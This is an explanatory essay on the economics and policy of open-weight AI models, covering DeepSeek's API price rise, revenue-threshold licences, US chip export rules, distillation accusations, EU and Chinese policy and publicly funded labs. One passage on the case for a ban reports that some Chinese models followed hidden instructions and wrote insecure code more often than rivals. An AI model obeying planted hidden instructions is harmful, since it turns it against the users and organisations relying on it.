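Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Announces API Price Hike* reports that an analyst at KB Securities, a South Korean broker, had expected prices to no more than double, because other companies could host the same models for less if DeepSeek charged too much. Even off-peak prices more than doubled. The analyst's reasoning may still be right over a longer period, but hosts can undercut DeepSeek only if they have spare chips. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reports that demand for computing was outrunning supply, and that Tencent Cloud raised prices twice and Z.ai three times in the same year.

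Higher API prices could help the supply of open models, because a developer that earns more from its API can afford to train more models. KB Securities thinks DeepSeek mainly wants money for computing power, and the company is reportedly working on a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia. However, a developer that earns more from its API also has more reason to protect that business by no longer publishing its models' weights.

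### Licences with a revenue threshold

Some developers look for a middle course, in which they publish the weights but ask large companies to pay. The licences differ in what they count:

| Model | Who needs the developer's permission | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Hosts whose whole corporate group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months | Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3" |
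| MiniMax M3 | Anyone whose commercial products using the model bring in more than $20 million a year | Smaller businesses must send a notice; all commercial products must display the name; no military use |
| MiniMax M2.7, an earlier model | Every commercial user | Products must display the name |
| DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 | Nobody | Copies must include the MIT licence notice |

Under the K3 licence on Hugging Face, a hosting company with total revenue of $25 million, including $1 million from the model, needs an agreement with Moonshot because all its revenue counts. Under MiniMax's M3 licence, also on Hugging Face, the same company only has to send an email. A legal research firm that earns $30 million a year from an app with the model built in needs MiniMax's written permission but not Moonshot's, because K3's rule covers only businesses that let customers use the model more or less directly.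 Fine-tuning the model first makes no difference, since both licences extend to derivative models.

Interconnected calls K3's threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot can therefore ask nearly all of them for a share of their revenue, which would reduce the kind of loss in the example above. It can also refuse to sign, or demand a minimum price. Customers who chose an open model to avoid depending on one company would then depend on Moonshot, unless they could run 1.56 terabytes of weights themselves.

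Li (2026), writing for the Chinese trade site IT168, compares these terms to those of MongoDB and Elasticsearch, two database makers that changed their open-source licences to stop cloud companies profiting from their work without paying. Li regards this as a sign of a maturing market. The terms do not always get stricter. MiniMax's licence for M3 is looser than its licence for M2.7, also on Hugging Face, which required permission for all commercial use.

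Li also argues that the supply is resilient because companies publish models for different reasons, so if one stops, another will see an advantage in opening its own. This is a good reply to Alderson as long as the companies face separate problems, but a chip shortage or a new law could affect all the Chinese developers at once.

### Chips that other countries control

The best open-weight developers are Chinese, but they want American-designed chips, and the US government decides who may buy them. Its policy has been mixed. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some chips, including NVIDIA's H200, and began reviewing applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. In May it clarified that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever they operate.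 Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* adds that data centres that had received such chips without a licence could keep using them for the time being.

Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres owned by others, for example in Malaysia. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 now requires licences for renting large amounts of computing power too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

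The effect on users would be larger than a single late release. The lag behind closed models keeps growing until a better open model appears, and K3.1 Pro started about two months behind. If Moonshot were the only open developer, and every model started two months behind, the average lag would be:

with a release every 6 months: 2 + (6 ÷ 2) = 5 months

with a release every 12 months: 2 + (12 ÷ 2) = 8 months

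Releases from other developers would fill some of the gap, but Chinese developers face the same rule. A company with less computing power would also probably start further behind. But a shortage of computing power encourages developers to make their models more efficient. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to Z.ai, matches models three or four times its size.

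The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* is more pessimistic than GLM-5.4 alone would justify. Nobody can measure the rule's effect yet, because it is only weeks old and the models it might delay are still in training.

### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

Open developers also learn from the closed models they compete with. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

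People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes one unnamed American official as saying Washington considers it the main reason they have done so. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as standard practice.

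The White House's most specific accusation was that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denies this, and Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Lambert also doubts it because of the dates. When K3 came out on July 16, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days because of the June shutdown. That is very little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. The dates do not rule out distillation from older Claude models.

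Z.ai's experience suggests that distillation does matter to some companies. The Business Times reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, and that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it poses a problem for the theory that open models limit closed providers. If open developers need closed models' answers to keep up, closed providers can weaken their competitors by guarding those answers better. Alderson adds that distillation needs a strong base model, so it can't replace expensive pre-training.

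### American policy from 2024 to 2026

The American government's public position has favoured open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for specific warning signs and be ready to act on them.

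The Trump administration was more favourable to open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It described them as valuable to start-ups, researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a closed provider, and it wanted American open models to become the world's standard. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and promised to help researchers and start-ups get computing power.

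Officials were meanwhile considering ways to keep Chinese models out of the United States. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* lists several attempts from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations, and circulated draft rules against Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation stopped all of these, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 was released.

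A ban looked possible in July 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises *New York Times* reporting that senior officials had spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers. According to this account, OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them. This is compatible with Amodei's denial that Anthropic ever sought a ban on open-weight models, since a restriction on Chinese companies is much narrower.

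The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. It left room for later action by distinguishing between kinds of distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials accepted ordinary distillation as part of open development but called large-scale, covert distillation theft, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for it. The September advisory and the November chip rule likewise concerned how Chinese companies build their models and left Americans free to use them.

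### Arguments about a ban

Supporters of restrictions can cite security evidence. Some Chinese models have followed hidden instructions or written insecure code more often than their rivals, and the political censorship in their weights remains when others download and run them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, adds that code written for a start-up may reach a defence contractor, so nobody can neatly separate sensitive uses from ordinary ones. It also argues that free Chinese models take customers from American open developers.

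That last effect could help or hurt customers. A ban would give companies like Amazon and Meta more users for their open models, and perhaps a reason to make better ones. But it would also remove the rivals that seem to have prompted them to publish. If the best open model an American firm could legally use were Ergo instead of K3.1 Pro, closed providers could charge that firm more, according to the formula for the highest price a provider can charge. Axios reported that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

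*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues against using national security powers to settle what is really an intellectual property complaint. A company that thinks a rival stole its work can go to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. The article proposes that every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, be tested for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks and pass before entering the market.

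The article also calls for regulators to withdraw a model if later testing reveals a flaw. Withdrawal would work for a closed model but could only stop new hosting of an open one. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that regular government testing would cost $60 million a year, and recommends published tests followed by targeted restrictions rather than an outright ban.

### Who a ban could reach

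A ban would mostly affect companies that openly sell access to the models. People who run Qwen on their own laptops would have little to fear, because enforcing the ban against them would be hard without searching private computers. A bank that uses K3 internally would probably stop, because its auditors would ask about it. Amazon and Microsoft would certainly stop hosting K3. Most people can run the largest models only through a host, so this alone would cut most American customers off from K3, while small Chinese models would stay in wide use.

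The Entity List might not do even that. Z.ai is already on it, yet *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Z.ai's models into their products. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and they send it very little when they download a public file.

A more suitable power is the Commerce Department's programme for information and communications technology, which can block transactions with companies controlled by foreign adversaries. The department used it in June 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to ban a whole category of Chinese technology in connected cars. It could similarly target Moonshot by name, or define a category of Chinese models that nobody may host.

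Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading weights as receiving "information", which some of these laws exempt, and not as a transaction, Interconnected reports. But a host that signs a revenue agreement with Moonshot is plainly doing business with it. K3's licence therefore makes the model easier to ban than DeepSeek V4, which hosts can use without contacting its developer. Washington could use such a ban to cut off the licence revenue meant to pay for future models.

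Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Perplexity, an American company, made R1 1776 by modifying DeepSeek's weights, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made DeepSeek-R1-70B by modifying Meta's. A ban that included all models derived from Chinese ones would cover a great deal of American work, but if it applied only to the originals, developers could easily avoid it by fine-tuning a model slightly and renaming it.

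### The European exemption and its limits

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers who release their models openly. Developers of general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt from this requirement if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

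The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number is:

training calculations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens. As a leading model, it was very likely trained on more than that. The exemption therefore helps small and medium-sized open models but does not apply to the open models that come closest to the best closed ones.

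K3 would probably also fail on its licence. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require separate commercial terms for particular uses or set limits based on the number of users. Under the same guidelines, people who adapt a model generally become responsible for the modified version as its developer only if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less than that.

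None of this bans publication, but a developer can avoid the duties by excluding Europe. Meta's licence for Llama 4 did not give people and companies based in the EU the right to use the models, though they could use products that others had built with them. A German firm could easily download the models but would have no licence to build on them.

### China's support and its second thoughts

Chinese policy has encouraged openness. In its August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, the State Council called for open-source projects with international influence and encouraged universities to count students' contributions to such projects towards a degree. According to Asia Business Daily, KB Securities believes China promotes AI as a widely accessible public good. Publishing Chinese models also serves Beijing's interests abroad, since foreign companies come to rely on them.

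These interests could change if officials decided the models were too valuable to share. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had met leading technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In 2020, while Washington was pressing for the sale of TikTok, China set a legal precedent by adding recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export.

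Moonshot released K3's weights later that month and K3.1 Pro's in November, so if there was a restriction, it had not stopped the release of the strongest Chinese models. Alibaba's decision to close Qwen4-Max would fit such a policy, but it fits Alibaba's commercial interests just as well, and there is no evidence that officials asked for it.

A Chinese government order to stop publishing open models would damage the supply more than an American ban on companies using Chinese models. The rest of the world would still have the models under an American ban, but nobody would get the next version if Chinese companies had to stop publishing.

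### Public and non-profit models

Universities, charities and governments can publish models without having to earn the money back. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Apertus, like OLMo from the non-profit Ai2, came with its training data and methods as well as its weights, so other people could continue the work if the money ran out.

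Their budgets are small, however. In August 2025 America's National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised Ai2 $152 million over five years for open models, or about $30 million a year. The full grant would cover a fraction of the cost of one leading system. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, or about $152 million every six hours, although that pays for much besides AI models. OpenEuroLLM, a joint project of about 20 European organisations, started with €37.4 million.

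Supporters have suggested something bigger. Lambert's ATOM Project called in 2025 for an American open-model lab with at least 10,000 of the best chips. The Business Times gives a rental price of $7.19 an hour for NVIDIA's B300 chip in late November 2026, so a year's use would cost:

10,000 × $7.19 × 8,760 hours = $630 million

A long contract would be cheaper per hour, but the lab would also need data and well-paid staff. Ten governments could split the bill at about $63 million each, close to what *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes spending on testing models alone. Rich countries could afford this, provided they agree on who runs the lab and keep paying even if the first model disappoints some of them. The lab would not match a closed company that spends billions, but it could produce a decent model that would remain available even if companies changed their strategies.

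A government that funds a model may want to influence its answers about the government, and a future government can end the funding. Published data and several independent funders would make interference easier to notice and harder to carry out.

Governments also buy a lot of AI. A health ministry that needs a medical model could pay a company to develop one on condition that it publishes the weights. Other countries' hospitals could then use the model, paying only to run it. This suits jobs that a modest model can do well. A ministry that wants the best system has less bargaining power, because OpenAI and Anthropic can sell to other customers.

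### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Closed AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without risking lawsuits for collusion. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that any lab using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

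A release schedule would address a weakness of American open models: nobody knows whether there will be another. A hospital could plan around yearly releases, but it cannot plan around OpenAI's single gpt-oss release. The labs would also pay for training, so taxpayers would not have to.

Such releases would restrain closed providers less if the models were older. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If the labs released models as good as those they had sold six months earlier, their current models could handle tasks about twice as long (2^(6 ÷ 5.5) = 2.1). With a year's delay, the tasks could be about 4.5 times as long. The labs would press for the longer delay, and they could cite the risk evaluations as a respectable reason to postpone the most capable models further.

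The bargain would also harm competition by allowing companies that already dominate the market to work together. Their cooperation against distillation would slow the open developers who now put the most pressure on them. A lab that valued its secrets more than the protection could decline the bargain, and Anthropic, which has never published the weights of a Claude model, might well do so.
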